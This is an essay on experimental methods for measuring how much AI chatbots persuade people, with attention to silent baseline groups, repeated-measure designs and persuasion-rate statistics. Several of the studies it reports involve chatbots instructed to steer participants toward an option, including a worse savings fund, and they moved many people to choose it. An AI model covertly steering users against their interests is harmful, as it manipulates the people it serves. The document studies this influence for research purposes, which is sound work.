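A later experiment shows how asking for reasons could change a baseline rate. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), Wilson, Lisle and colleagues showed 43 students five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous ones, mostly of cats. Half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster. The others wrote about their choice of degree and university. Everyone rated the posters, then was unexpectedly offered one to take home and chose it while nobody was watching.

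An art poster was the choice of 20 of the 21 students who had written about their studies and 14 of the 22 who had given reasons. If an agent's target option had been a humorous poster, the baseline rate would have been 5% in the first group and 36% in the second. With so few students, the true difference could plausibly be from about 10 to 50 percentage points, but even 10 would matter in a persuasion experiment.

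Wilson and colleagues think the students found it easier to explain what was good about a funny cat poster than about a Monet, and then adopted the opinion their reasons implied. About three weeks later, the students who had given reasons were less satisfied with their posters. The effect on ratings appeared mainly among students who had taken few art courses. Wilson and colleagues would not expect it for something like a can opener, where the reasons that come to mind are probably the real ones. Savings accounts are more like can openers than paintings in this respect, but someone who knows little about them may still be swayed by whichever feature is easiest to describe.

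Asking both groups for reasons before they choose biases the comparison unless giving reasons changes choices equally in both. People who have just talked to an agent can draw on its arguments, whereas people in the silent group have to find their own. If writing reasons raised the share choosing the option the agent argued for from 30% to 40% in the silent group but left it at 70% in the agent group, the measured influence would fall from 40 percentage points to 30.

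The easiest remedy is to record the choice first and ask for reasons on the next page, as the script does, so that the request for reasons can't affect the choice. But people may then defend their choice instead of recalling how they made it. Asking for reasons before the choice may capture more of what was on their minds, but it could also change the decision, which is the worse risk when the main aim is to measure influence on choices.

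Asking afterwards doesn't remove the problem if people make several decisions in a row, since they will expect to explain the later ones. To check for this, the researcher can split the silent group at random and ask only half for reasons. With 600 people in the silent group and a baseline rate near 30%, the difference between the halves has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the test could detect an effect like the one with the posters, but not a small one. Splitting the agent group too would show whether giving reasons changes the agent's measured influence.

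### What people can't report

In Nisbett and Wilson's survey, nobody who judged the stockings gave the stockings' position as a reason. When interviewers asked directly whether position had mattered, almost everyone said no, some with a worried look at the interviewer.

Another of their experiments checked people's reports against what amounts to a silent baseline. The researchers had 81 students memorise pairs of words and then answer questions such as naming a detergent. Some pairs, such as "ocean-moon", were meant to prompt a particular answer, in this case the brand Tide. These pairs raised the share of students giving the expected answers from 10% to 20%. When asked why they had given an answer, students almost never mentioned the words they had memorised, and offered reasons such as "My mother uses Tide".

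When Nisbett and Wilson asked about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected their answers. The researchers divided the number of students who reported an influence by the number actually influenced, which they estimated by comparing students who had seen the relevant pair with students who hadn't. For the eight expected answers, this ratio ranged from 0 to 244%. Students sometimes missed an influence altogether and sometimes greatly overreported it, so asking participants whether the agent influenced them can't replace a silent group.

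People will even explain choices they didn't make. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at once in only 13% of 354 such trials, and in no more than 26% by the most generous count. Three raters who didn't know which trials involved a switch found the explanations equally detailed, emotional and confident on both kinds of trial. Some participants cited features that only the rejected face had.

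Johansson told the BPS Research Digest, a British Psychological Society publication, that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the switch but were too polite to mention it.

Other researchers think the case against self-reports goes too far. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) ran five studies in which people chose between options with several features and then described how they had decided. The researchers inferred each person's method from their choices and compared it with the description. Accuracy varied a lot but was often high, and higher than a sample of decision scientists had predicted. *People confabulate with high confidence* offers a way to reconcile the two sets of findings by proposing that people confidently invent reasons mainly when they had little basis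 for the decision. If so, stated reasons will be least reliable when people have weak preferences, which is also when an agent can probably influence them most.

*Telling More Than We Can Know* acknowledges that people report causes accurately when those causes are noticeable and plausible. An agent's open argument for an account is noticeable and plausible, but a "Featured" label or a place at the end of a list may be neither. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stockings study tested the wrong thing, because people can know how they reached a decision without knowing what caused them to reach it that way. Even if that is right, the reasons people give don't measure influence, which concerns the cause.

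The comparison between conditions doesn't depend on settling this dispute. If people are assigned to groups at random, and 60% mention interest after talking to the agent but 10% do in the silent group, then the agent changed what people say about their choice. To test separately whether interest drove the choice, the researcher could have the agent leave interest out for some participants and see whether fewer of them choose the account.

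### Preferences people form on the spot

People in the silent group may have no settled preference to report. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct their preferences when asked, using whatever the question brings to mind. If so, the baseline rate partly reflects the question.

One example from BIT's trial concerns an estimate, not a preference. Participants first said whether more or fewer than 100 babies are born each day in the US, or 50,000 in another version of the question, and then guessed the actual figure. The question stated that the first number was random. Among people answering alone, the median guess was about 600 after the low number and 24,000 after the high one. People who had to consult the chatbot gave median guesses fairly close to the correct figure, about 9,900, in both versions. The chatbot therefore raised the median by about 8,000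 in the low-number version and lowered it by roughly 14,000 in the other.

Some reported effects of wording are less robust. An experiment published in 1993 found that people favour an option with striking good and bad points more when asked which option to choose than when asked which to reject. *Accentuation and compatibility* repeated the experiment with 1,026 people and eight decisions. Two decisions gave results similar to the original, two gave the opposite result and four showed no effect, and the average effect was almost exactly zero.

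A silent baseline is still useful when people construct their preferences as they answer, since an agent can influence people who had never thought about the matter before. But a result from one wording of the question may not hold for another, so when a decision is unfamiliar, it is worth writing two or three reasonable versions, assigning them at random in both conditions and reporting the influence for each.

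### Thinking harder or taking advice

BIT also tested a chatbot meant to make people think without telling them what to do. BIT instructed it to ask open-ended questions, such as what a successful outcome would look like, and not to offer solutions. People using either this chatbot or the ordinary one spent about 9 minutes 50 seconds on the survey, while those answering alone took 6 minutes. Comparing the two chatbots therefore helps separate the effect of advice from the effect of thinking longer.

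In one question, participants had booked a hotel room for a club meeting and then learned that the library was offering a better room for free. Some had already paid the full $300, which they couldn't get back. Others had paid only a $30 deposit and would owe the rest on the day. The ordinary chatbot recommended the library in both cases. BIT's estimates imply these shares choosing it:

| Already paid | Alone | Reflection chatbot | Advice chatbot |
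|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | 77% | 70% | 84% |
| $300 | 48% | 47% | 68% |

Among people who had paid in full, the advice chatbot raised the library's share by 20 points compared with answering alone, while the reflection chatbot hardly changed it. Extra thinking therefore doesn't seem to explain the effect of the advice. Among those who had paid only the deposit, reflection lowered the library's share by 7 points, so encouraging people to think can also influence their choices.

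Two other questions showed a similar pattern. In the births question, the random number still shifted the median guess by about 20,000 when people used the reflection chatbot, not significantly less than when they answered alone. The other question asked whether to abandon a taxi route that was more reliable than the alternative. People answering alone were 32 points more likely to abandon it if they had just heard that it made a passenger miss a flight than if they had heard that the trip went well. The advice chatbot cut this gap to 10 points. With the reflection chatbot, the gap was about 25 points, which was not a significant reduction.

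The reflection chatbot had the larger effect on a moral question. People are much more willing to approve of switching a runaway train to a track where it will kill one person instead of five than of pushing a man in front of it to save the five. The reflection chatbot narrowed this gap from about 71 points to 56, while the advice chatbot had no significant effect. BIT suggests that the questions led people to notice how similar the two cases are.

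More participants dropped out when they had to use a chatbot. Of those who started, 94% finished in the group without one, compared with 70% in the advice group and 65% in the reflection group. BIT calculated that, in the worst case, this uneven dropout could shrink or reverse several of its results. The comparison between the two chatbot groups is more reliable than comparing either with people answering alone, because their dropout rates were similar.

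The reflection chatbot is also an imperfect substitute for thinking alone, because it was allowed to point out common mistakes in reasoning. A silent group with a few extra minutes and no chatbot would be a cleaner test, as long as the researcher doesn't ask people to write down their reasons during that time.

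## Using a separate silent group or asking the same people twice

A silent group can take up half the participants in an experiment, and none of them meets the agent. The alternative is to ask each person for a choice, let the agent make its case, and ask again. The first answer is an unprompted preference because it comes before any contact with the agent, and it comes from the same person whose final choice we want to explain. However, people also change their answers without an agent, and answering once may alter how they respond to one.

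### Four designs in one table

Suppose 1,200 people choose between the two savings accounts, and the agent promotes Account B, which pays more but locks the money away. The researcher randomly assigns 300 people to each row of this table.

| Group | Chose B at first | Chose B at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Asked twice, with the agent in between | 30% | 62% |
| Asked twice, with silence in between | 30% | 32% |
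| Asked once, after the agent | – | 70% |
| Asked once, in silence | – | 30% |

A design with **a separate silent group** uses only the bottom two rows. Each person chooses once, as in the earlier savings example, and the agent's influence is 70 − 30 = 40 points.

**Before-and-after measurement with no silent group** needs only the top row. People choose, talk to the agent and choose again. The share choosing B rises by 32 points, and the researcher has to assume the agent caused all of it.

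**Before-and-after measurement in both groups** uses the top two rows. The silent group waits about as long as a chat would take, then answers again. Its share rises by 2 points. Subtracting this from the chat group's 32-point rise puts the agent's influence at 30 points.

**Solomon's four-group design** uses the whole table. Richard Solomon, an American psychologist, proposed it in 1949 to find out whether a first test changes the effect of whatever follows it. Here the agent's influence is 30 points among people who had already answered and 40 among people who hadn't, so the first question reduced it by 10:

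(62 − 32) − (70 − 30) = −10

The first question made little difference in the silent condition (32% against 30%) but more with the agent (62% against 70%), perhaps because some people who had already picked Account A stuck with it.

The drawback of Solomon's design is that it needs many participants. Even with 1,200 people, the 10-point reduction has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. The agent's average influence across both halves of the experiment, 35 points, has a margin of only about 5. Measuring the reduction as precisely as the average influence would take four times as many people.

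### Why answers move without an agent

One reason is regression to the mean, the tendency of people with extreme first answers to give less extreme ones later. Suppose 900 people rate their liking for Account B from 0 to 100. A third have a settled view of 30, a third 50 and a third 70. Each time they answer, a random third of each group give a rating 20 points below their settled view, another third give one 20 points above it, and the rest give their settled view.

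A researcher who wants to test the agent on people who dislike Account B picks the 300 who answered 30 or less. Of these, 100 answered 10 and 200 answered 30, so the average is 23.3. But 100 of the 300 have a settled view of 50 and happened to answer low. When the researcher asks all 300 again, they are as likely to answer above their settled views as below them, so their average answer is the average of their settled views, 36.7. The average has risen by about 13 points, although nobody has said anything in favour of the account.

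If the average and spread of the answers are the same both times, the usual prediction is

expected second answer = group average + r × (first answer − group average)

where r is the correlation between the two answers. In this example r is 0.5. If it were 0.8, the same people would drift from 23 to about 29.

The average for all 900 people stays at 50, so regression to the mean doesn't bias the result when a study includes everyone and the agent always promotes the same option. It does bias the result if the agent argues against whatever each person said first, because low answers drift up and high answers drift down, and both changes look like persuasion. Across all 900 people, this would produce about 9 points of apparent persuasion even if the agent said nothing.

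People also have real second thoughts. Someone who picks the locked account may remember two minutes later that the car needs repairs. Being asked again can suggest that the researcher expects a different answer, or prompt people to repeat the first one. These effects can shift the average of a whole group, so a study needs to measure them in people who answer twice without an agent.

### An AI that always took the other side

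Drift is directly relevant to *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026). In this study, people rated how far they agreed with a statement, such as "Social media are making people stupid", on a scale of 0 to 100. They did so before a conversation with GPT-5, after each of its messages and again at the end. GPT-5 argued for the statement if the first rating was 50 or below, and against it otherwise.

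A control group of nine people talked to the AI about something else, such as whether dogs are better than cats, while rating an unrelated statement. This placebo conversation lets us estimate unaided drift and subtract it, but with so few people the estimate is rough. The groups that discussed the statement they rated had 32 people for standard statements, 106 for personal decisions and 24 for spoken conversations. All three moved significantly further in the model's direction than the control group did, so drift is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Moore and colleagues caution that they collected data from some groups at different times, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

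In another 84 conversations about social media, people fell into two clusters. One cluster of 44 people moved by an average of about 4 points. The other 40 people moved by about 44 points, mostly early on, and then partly moved back. People who had agreed more strongly at first were more likely to be in the second cluster. Their agreement had more room to fall, and it would also have drifted further without any argument. Drift alone is a poor explanation for a 44-point change, but it could partly explain why the strongest believers appeared the most persuadable.

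Asking participants after every message shows when they change their minds, which a separate silent group cannot do. But Moore and colleagues acknowledge that repeated questions can change people's behaviour and may encourage them to settle on an answer. Asking a random half of participants only at the start and the end would show how much the repeated questions affect the results.

### What a first answer adds to precision

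People differ in how much they like Account B before the experiment begins, which makes a small influence hard to detect. A first answer from each person lets the researcher adjust for some of these differences.

Suppressing differences in scale, let the estimate from a single measurement have a variance of 1, and let r be the correlation between people's first and final answers. If the researcher subtracts each person's first answer from the final one and compares these change scores between groups, the variance becomes 1 + 1 − 2r, or 2(1 − r), provided both answers are equally spread out. The researcher can instead adjust for the first answer by using a regression to predict the final answer from it and comparing what the prediction leaves unexplained. This gives a variance of 1 − r², because the first answer explains a share r² of the variance.

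| Correlation between the answers | Change scores | Adjusting for the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.40 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

When people's first and second answers have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the first answer gives 360 people the precision of 1,000 people asked once. When the correlation is below 0.5, change scores are less precise than ignoring the first answer, because subtracting it adds more noise than it removes. Adjusting gives a lower variance than subtracting by (1 − r)² times the variance of the answers, where r is the correlation. Apart from a small loss of precision from adjusting in small samples, there is no reason to prefer change scores for precision.

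The gain from asking twice is often smaller for choices than for ratings, because a persuasive agent weakens the correlation between the two answers. In the savings table, the share choosing B rose from 30% to 62% after the agent spoke. Even if nobody abandoned B, the correlation between first and final choices in that group could be no higher than 0.51, so first choices would leave at least about 74% of the variance in final choices unexplained. A researcher who calculates the sample size from a correlation measured in a silent group may therefore recruit too few people.

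### Whether a first answer commits people

Asking first may lead people to stick to an answer for the sake of consistency, pay attention to different considerations, or guess what the experiment is about. *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) tested for these problems by comparing designs across six studies. It found that asking repeatedly tended to give the same results as asking once, with much greater precision, and encouraged other researchers to use repeated measures.

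In a much larger test, asking people twice made the effects 20% smaller on average, with a 95% interval from about 12% to 29%. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, ran six political experiments with 13,163 US adults from three survey panels. The earlier studies may have been too small to detect this reduction.

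Three of the six experiments were effectively Solomon designs, because they randomized both whether people answered beforehand and which message they saw. One told some people that foreign aid makes up about 1% of the federal budget. In the sample from the survey company Prolific, this raised support for aid spending by 11 points out of 100 among people asked once, but by only 7 among people who had already answered. Across the three experiments, answering beforehand reduced the measured effect by an average of 21%, but it also reduced the standard errors by between 31% and 48%. The formula for adjustment predicts a 40% reduction when r is 0.8, since the standard error is the square root of the variance.

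Suppose that asking a first question reduces the measured effect by 20% and the standard error by 40%. Asking twice then gives a more accurate estimate on average, unless the true effect is more than four times the standard error from asking once. In the savings example, that standard error is a little under 4 points with 300 people in each group, so asking once is better if the agent's influence is 40 points, and asking twice is better if it is 5. If the aim is only to detect whether the agent has any influence, asking twice is better in both cases, because the standard error shrinks by a larger percentage than the effect.

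Putting other questions between the two answers doesn't seem to help. Jordan and colleagues varied the distance between the answers and found that effects became very slightly smaller as it grew. When they asked people whether their views had changed, half of those whose answers had moved said their views were about the same. Effects shrank by 54% among people who correctly reported whether they had changed, and by only 2% among the rest. This fits the idea that people try to be consistent when they remember what they said. However, the messages affected who reported correctly, so the two sets of people aren't strictly comparable.

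These experiments used short messages and survey opinions. A first answer might matter more with a chatbot that can reply "but you said you preferred Account A", so it makes sense to hide that answer from it unless the chatbot would normally see it.

### Measuring movement towards advice

Psychologists who study advice have long collected a first answer on purpose. In the judge-advisor method, a person (the judge) makes an estimate, hears an advisor's estimate and then gives a final one. The weight of advice is the fraction of the distance to the advice that the person travels:

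weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that 6,000 babies are born each day in the US, then sees a chatbot's estimate of 10,000 and changes the guess to 7,000. The guess moved 1,000 of the 4,000 toward the chatbot's estimate, so the weight of advice is 1,000 ÷ 4,000, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, 0.5 means they split the difference, and 1 means they adopted it.

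Regression to the mean can look like advice-taking here too. If the advice equals the average of everyone's first estimates, drift alone produces an average weight of 1 − r, which is 0.5 in the ratings example and 0.2 at a correlation of 0.8. People who answer twice in quick succession may repeat themselves and drift less. The researcher can measure the drift by giving a silent group the same chance to revise and calculating how far its members move towards the advice they never saw. If the average weight is 0.40 with the agent and 0.15 in silence, the advice accounts for 0.25.

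The measure is also unreliable when people already agree with the advisor or nearly do. Someone who goes from 9,900 to 10,100 after hearing 10,000 gets a weight of 2, and someone who started at exactly 10,000 has an undefined weight. Researchers may drop such cases or cap the values at 0 and 1. If they drop them, the average describes only people who disagreed at first. A choice between two savings accounts has no numerical distance to measure, so the researcher has to compare the shares of people who chose each account.

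### Losing people because of their first choice

Asking participants for a first answer also gives researchers a new reason to exclude some of them. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether persuaders succeed by working out what the other person knows and wants. In the third experiment, people chose one of three policy proposals, exchanged messages with a persuader and chose again. The persuader was either another participant or o3, an OpenAI model.

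The researchers had already surveyed people's preferences, for instance about school budgets and animal welfare. They used these to calculate which proposal each person should choose at first, given the facts that person had seen. They kept only the trials in which the person's first choice matched the calculation, which left 146 of the 370 completed trials.

The filter meant that a success was usually a real switch, because the game generally had the persuader argue for a different proposal from the calculated favourite. But the results describe only people whose first choices matched a simple scoring of three listed features. The scoring recorded whether people liked, disliked or were indifferent to each feature, but not how much they cared. It would therefore misjudge someone who cared a great deal about animals and only slightly about budgets, as well as anyone who had a reason that wasn't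 on the list or who read carelessly.

Excluding these people could raise or lower the measured influence. Careless readers might have switched more often even in the silent condition, while people who choose according to the listed features should be the easiest to persuade with new facts about those features.

The filter also removed 75% of the trials with o3 and 49% of those with human persuaders. People made their first choice before any messages, so o3's messages can't have caused this gap. It may be chance, since only 79 people took part and each played up to five rounds. o3's most striking result, a 94% success rate when it could see the other person's survey answers, comes from the 18 of 83 trials that remained. Human persuaders succeeded in 54% of their remaining trials, which numbered 48 out of 100. Moore and colleagues found that o3's lead in this condition was still significant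 with the excluded trials included, so the filter alone doesn't explain it.

It is harder to say how much of the 94% was due to o3's influence. Moore and colleagues compared success rates with a benchmark of 7.5%, the most that a persuader revealing facts at random could achieve against a perfectly consistent computer program. People who are simply asked to choose again might switch proposals more or less often than that. Moore and colleagues could have measured how often they do with a silent group that made both choices under the same filter. If 20% of that group had switched to the persuader's proposal, o3's influence would have been 74 percentage points.

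### Giving the same people both conditions

Some experiments put every participant through both conditions. Each person might make two similar savings decisions in random order, one with the agent and one in silence. This gives two results per person, but people who meet the agent first still have its arguments in mind when they make the silent decision.

Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, work out what this carryover does to the estimate. Let τ be the agent's true influence, and let δ be the average carryover from starting in silence minus the average carryover from starting with the agent. The comparisons then give:

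- first decision: τ
- second decision: τ + δ
- both decisions combined: τ + δ/2

Suppose the agent's true influence is 40 points, and meeting the agent first makes people 20 points more likely to choose the target option later in silence. If starting in silence has no carryover, δ is −20. Comparing the groups on their first decision gives the correct 40, comparing them on their second gives 20, and averaging the two gives 30.

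Many researchers test for carryover and combine the data if they find none. Liu and Zhang show that this is unsafe, because the test is usually weaker than the test for the effect itself. When they artificially lowered one group's second answers by 0.2 points on a three-point scale, in data from about 450 people, the test still missed the change. They support giving people both conditions when there is good reason to expect equal carryover, and found that many published conclusions would hold even if carryover were unequal to a plausible degree. However, an agent and silence are unlikely to produce equal carryover. In that case, people's first decisions can still be analyzed alone as a valid experiment with a separate silent group.

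### Which design to use

A separate silent group, asked once, is the best default for a choice that people normally make once, such as opening an account. It suits studies especially well when the agent's influence is likely to be large, or when asking people beforehand would make them form a preference they didn't have.

Asking twice in both groups is better when the expected influence is small, participants are scarce or the outcome is a rating. It can also reveal opposing effects that cancel out in the average, because more people will switch in each direction than in the silent group. Researchers should adjust for the first answer statistically instead of subtracting it from the second. They should set any rule for excluding people based on their first answer in advance and apply it to both groups.

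Solomon's design makes the most sense at the start of a series of experiments on the same decision. If the first question turns out to make little difference, later experiments can ask the same people twice and use fewer participants, or they can ask each person only once if it makes a large difference.

Researchers can still use before-and-after answers to compare two agents without a silent group, as long as they randomly assign participants to the agents. The change that would have happened without either agent is then the same on average in both groups, so it cancels out of the comparison.

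## Calculating the agent's influence

Several standard methods compare the choices people make with an agent to those they make in a silent baseline, and these methods can lead to different conclusions about when the agent had more effect. The fund-choice experiment by Greubel and colleagues illustrates this, because the same chatbot sometimes helped people and sometimes misled them.

### Two funds, one always worse

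Participants set up a savings plan lasting six periods. In each period they had 100 units of experimental money, with 400 units worth £1. They first decided how much to invest in an index fund each period, from 15 to 100 units, and the rest went into an account that paid no interest. Then they chose one of two providers for the fund. Provider A charged 2 units per purchase and took 9% of the final value. Provider B charged 6 units per purchase and took 3%.

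Both providers' funds tracked the same index, so the fund's final value was

(amount invested − charge per purchase) × (1 − final fee) × growth

and the growth was the same with either provider. For someone investing 100 units, the first two terms come to 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 with A and 94 × 0.97 = 91.2 with B, so B was better whatever the market did. For someone investing 45, they come to 39.1 with A and 37.8 with B, so A was better. The switch comes just below 67 units. Participants saw the exact fees only after fixing the amount. Choosing the worse provider cost little, about 6 pence on average for someone investing 100 units, which gave people little reason to do the sums.

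Of 300 people who chose without advice, 191 (63.7%) picked the better fund. Another 600 first had to message a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which the researchers randomly assigned to promote one provider or the other. The chatbot had the fees and the amount the person was investing. Its instructions were to explain the providers in no more than three short sentences, and to steer anyone who seemed undecided or asked for a recommendation toward the provider it was promoting. People most commonly sent one message.

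When the chatbot promoted the better fund, 280 of 321 people (87.2%) chose it. When it promoted the worse fund, 183 of 279 (65.6%) chose it, and the other 34.4% chose the better fund.

### Helping or misleading

To ask whether the chatbot was better at helping people or at misleading them, let p be the share who chose the promoted fund after talking to it, and b the baseline rate for that fund. The three usual measures are

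influence = p − b

persuasion rate = (p − b) ÷ (1 − b)

odds ratio = (p ÷ (1 − p)) ÷ (b ÷ (1 − b))

The brackets below hold 95% intervals, which ignore any bias from the researchers having run the conditions one after another.

| Measure | Promoting the better fund | Promoting the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the promoted fund | 87.2% | 65.6% |
| Baseline rate | 63.7% | 36.3% |
| Influence, in percentage points | +23.6 (17.0 to 30.1) | +29.3 (21.5 to 37.1) |
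| Persuasion rate | 65% (51% to 75%) | 46% (35% to 55%) |
| Odds ratio | 3.9 (2.6 to 5.8) | 3.3 (2.4 to 4.7) |

The chatbot looks better at misleading people than at helping them if we measure its influence in percentage points, but better at helping by every other measure. The measures disagree because each defines equal success differently. If the chatbot had been exactly as good at misleading people as at helping them, the share choosing the worse fund would have been 87.2% by the raw share, 59.9% by percentage points, 77.6% by the persuasion rate and 69.0% by the odds ratio. The actual share was 65.6%, which exceeds only the percentage-point figure.

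The raw share is the easiest to dismiss, since it ignores the baseline rate.

A change in percentage points is the number of people in 100 who ended up with a different result, which is usually what matters for judging harm or benefit. But the largest possible change depends on how many people would have chosen the option without the agent. The chatbot could have added at most 36.3 points to the better fund's share and at most 63.7 to the worse fund's.

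The persuasion rate allows for this by counting only people who would not have chosen the promoted fund by themselves. It suits questions about the agent's skill, but it requires an extra assumption about how the agent affects everyone else.

The odds ratio treats the agent as multiplying everyone's odds by the same number. It is convenient for statistical models that adjust for people's characteristics, but readers often mistake it for a ratio of probabilities. When the odds ratio was 3.9, people were 1.4 times as likely to choose the better fund (87.2 ÷ 63.7), not 3.9 times as likely.

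Odds ratios also don't average sensibly across groups. Suppose an agent raises the share choosing a savings account from 10% to 50% among cautious customers and from 50% to 90% among the rest. The odds ratio is 9 in each group. If the groups are the same size, the overall share rises from 30% to 70%, and the overall odds ratio is only 5.4. The influence is 40 percentage points both in each group and overall. Two studies of equally persuasive agents can therefore report different odds ratios just because one had more varied participants.

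### How much of the gap is chance

The standard error of the influence is

√( p(1 − p) ÷ n₁ + b(1 − b) ÷ n₀ )

where n₁ is the number of people who met the agent and n₀ the number in the silent baseline. This gives 3.3 points for the better fund and 4.0 for the worse one. For the odds ratio, the calculation uses the logarithm, whose standard error comes from the four counts. For the better fund it is √(1/280 + 1/41 + 1/191 + 1/109), or 0.21.

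Both influences are measured against the same baseline group of 300 people, so an error in the baseline rate counts twice in the gap between them. If that group happened to contain too many good choosers, the chatbot would look worse at helping and better at misleading. The gap is about 6 points with a standard error of 6.5, so the experiment gives no good evidence that the chatbot moved more people when misleading them. The two influences would have been equal at a baseline rate of 60.8%, and the observed 63.7% could easily be that far off by chance.

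The gap between the persuasion rates is 19 points, with an interval from about 2 to 36, so chance is a less likely explanation for it. The odds ratios differ by a factor of 1.2, with an interval from 0.6 to 2.2.

Adding people to the silent baseline would have been the most efficient way to get a more precise estimate. With 300 more people in that group, the standard error of the 6-point gap would have fallen from 6.5 to 5.2 points. Spreading the same 300 people across the two chatbot groups would have reduced it only to 6.2.

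The better fund's share was 52.8 points higher when the chatbot promoted it than when the chatbot promoted its rival. Greubel and colleagues use this difference, which requires no baseline, as an overall measure of persuasiveness. It equals the sum of the two influences and shows how much the chatbot's instructions mattered, but we need the silent group to divide it into help and harm.

### Bank chatbots and human advisers

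Greubel and colleagues also presented the chatbot to 600 other people as belonging to their bank. Another participant played the bank and earned £2.50 if the customer chose the promoted fund. Customers knew that the bank's bonus depended on their choice, but not which choice would trigger it. Another 600 people got advice from a fellow participant, who earned the same bonus for getting them to choose the promoted fund.

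| Adviser | Chose the better fund when promoted | Influence | Persuasion rate | Chose the worse fund when promoted | Influence | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | +23.6 | 65% | 65.6% | +29.3 | 46% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | +26.3 | 72% | 64.8% | +28.5 | 45% |
| Human | 80.1% | +16.4 | 45% | 51.2% | +14.9 | 23% |

Telling people about the bank's interest made no detectable difference. The bank's chatbot outperformed the human advisers by 9.9 points when promoting the better fund and 13.6 when promoting the worse one, with standard errors of 2.8 and 4.1. A smaller group of 200 people talked to advisers who said they worked in finance. These advisers got 82.2% to choose the better fund and 61.6% to choose the worse one. Those rates fall between those of the other human advisers and the chatbots, but the group was too small to place them precisely.

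The chatbots rank above the ordinary human advisers on every measure, in both directions. The rankings have to match because, when two agents promote the same option to people with the same baseline rate, the agent with the larger final share also has the larger influence, persuasion rate and odds ratio. The choice of measure can change a ranking only when the baseline rates differ.

### The provider people already liked

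Without advice, most people chose provider B whether or not it was better for them. Greubel and colleagues suggest that people may have just looked for the lower management fee, which resembles the headline cost of a real fund. Because participants fixed their investment before any chat, we can group them by which provider was better for them and calculate the neutral chatbot's effect in each group.

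| Invested per period | Promoted provider | Baseline rate | With the chatbot | Influence | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 units or less | A (better) | 28% | 74% | +46 | 64% |
| 66 units or less | B (worse) | 72% | 84% | +12 | 44% |
| 67 units or more | B (better) | 88% | 95% | +7 | 59% |
| 67 units or more | A (worse) | 12% | 52% | +39 | 45% |

In percentage points, the chatbot seems nearly four times as effective at helping as at misleading for people who invested less, and more than five times as effective at misleading as at helping for people who invested more. Both large effects came from promoting provider A, which few people chose unprompted, so many people were left to persuade.

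The persuasion rates are much steadier, at about 60% for the better fund and 45% for the worse one, regardless of provider. Some of this steadiness is luck, since the intervals are wide, from 7% to 66% for the 44% estimate and from 16% to 80% for the 59% estimate. But the pattern fits a simple explanation, that the chatbot persuaded a fairly constant share of the people available to persuade, and a larger share when it promoted the better fund.

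### Where the persuasion rate comes from

The persuasion rate began as a way to study television. In *The Fox News Effect* (2007), DellaVigna and Kaplan compared US towns where Fox News, a conservative channel, had reached local cable by 2000 with towns where it hadn't. The channel's arrival raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. This gain understates the effect on viewers who could be persuaded, because most residents didn't watch the channel and some who did already voted Republican. DellaVigna and Kaplan therefore divided the gain by the extra share of people watching and by the share who weren't already voting Republican, with a correction for turnout. They estimated that Fox News had convinced 3 to 8% of its non-Republican viewers, or 11 to 28% if only people who watched for at least half an hour in a week counted as viewers.

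They applied the same idea to earlier experiments. In New Haven in 1998, canvassing raised turnout from 42.2% to 46.3%, although only 27% of the people assigned a visit actually received one. The persuasion rate was

(0.463 − 0.422) ÷ (0.27 × (1 − 0.422)) = 26%

A chatbot experiment needs a similar correction if some people assigned to the agent never talk to it. But *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (Jun and Lee, 2018; final version published 2023) showed that this calculation doesn't generally give the persuasion rate of any actual group of people, and that its result can exceed 100%.

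Suppose a bank offers its chatbot to randomly chosen customers, and half of them open the chat. Of those who open it, 10% would have taken the promoted account without chatting, and 90% take it after chatting. Of those who ignore the chat, 50% take the account either way. Overall, 30% of customers take the account when the chatbot isn't offered and 70% take it when the chatbot is offered, so the formula gives 0.40 ÷ (0.5 × 0.7), or 114%.

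The mistake is to combine the openers' exposure with the baseline rate for all customers. Among the openers, the persuasion rate is 80 ÷ 90, or 89%. The researcher can calculate this rate without knowing who in the silent group would have opened the chat. The share of customers who neither chat nor take the account falls from 70% without the offer to 25% with it. Dividing the 40-point rise in customers taking the account by this 45-point fall gives 89%.

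The fund-choice experiment avoids the problem because everyone assigned to the chatbot had to send it at least one message.

### When the agent puts some people off

Even when everyone talks to the agent, the simple formula gives the true persuasion rate only if the agent does not deter anyone who would have chosen the target option unaided. Jun and Lee (2025), in *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, consider this assumption plausible for persuasive messages, but note that distrust, annoyance or a feeling of coercion could make it false. It may also have been false for the fund chatbot, which had to explain how the providers differed even while promoting the worse one. Someone who would have misread the fees and chosen the worse provider unaided might have learned enough from the chatbot to choose the better one.

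Without the assumption, the data give only a range for the share of people the agent moved towards the target option, as in the savings example. That share is

- at least p − b, or zero if that is negative
- at most p or 1 − b, whichever is smaller.

The upper limit holds because everyone who moved chose the target option and wouldn't have chosen it alone. The chatbot moved between 23.6% and 36.3% of people towards the better fund when that was the target, and between 29.3% and 63.7% towards the worse fund when that was the target. For 63.7% to have moved to the worse fund, 34.4% would have to have moved away from it, so nearly everyone would have done the opposite of what they would have done alone.

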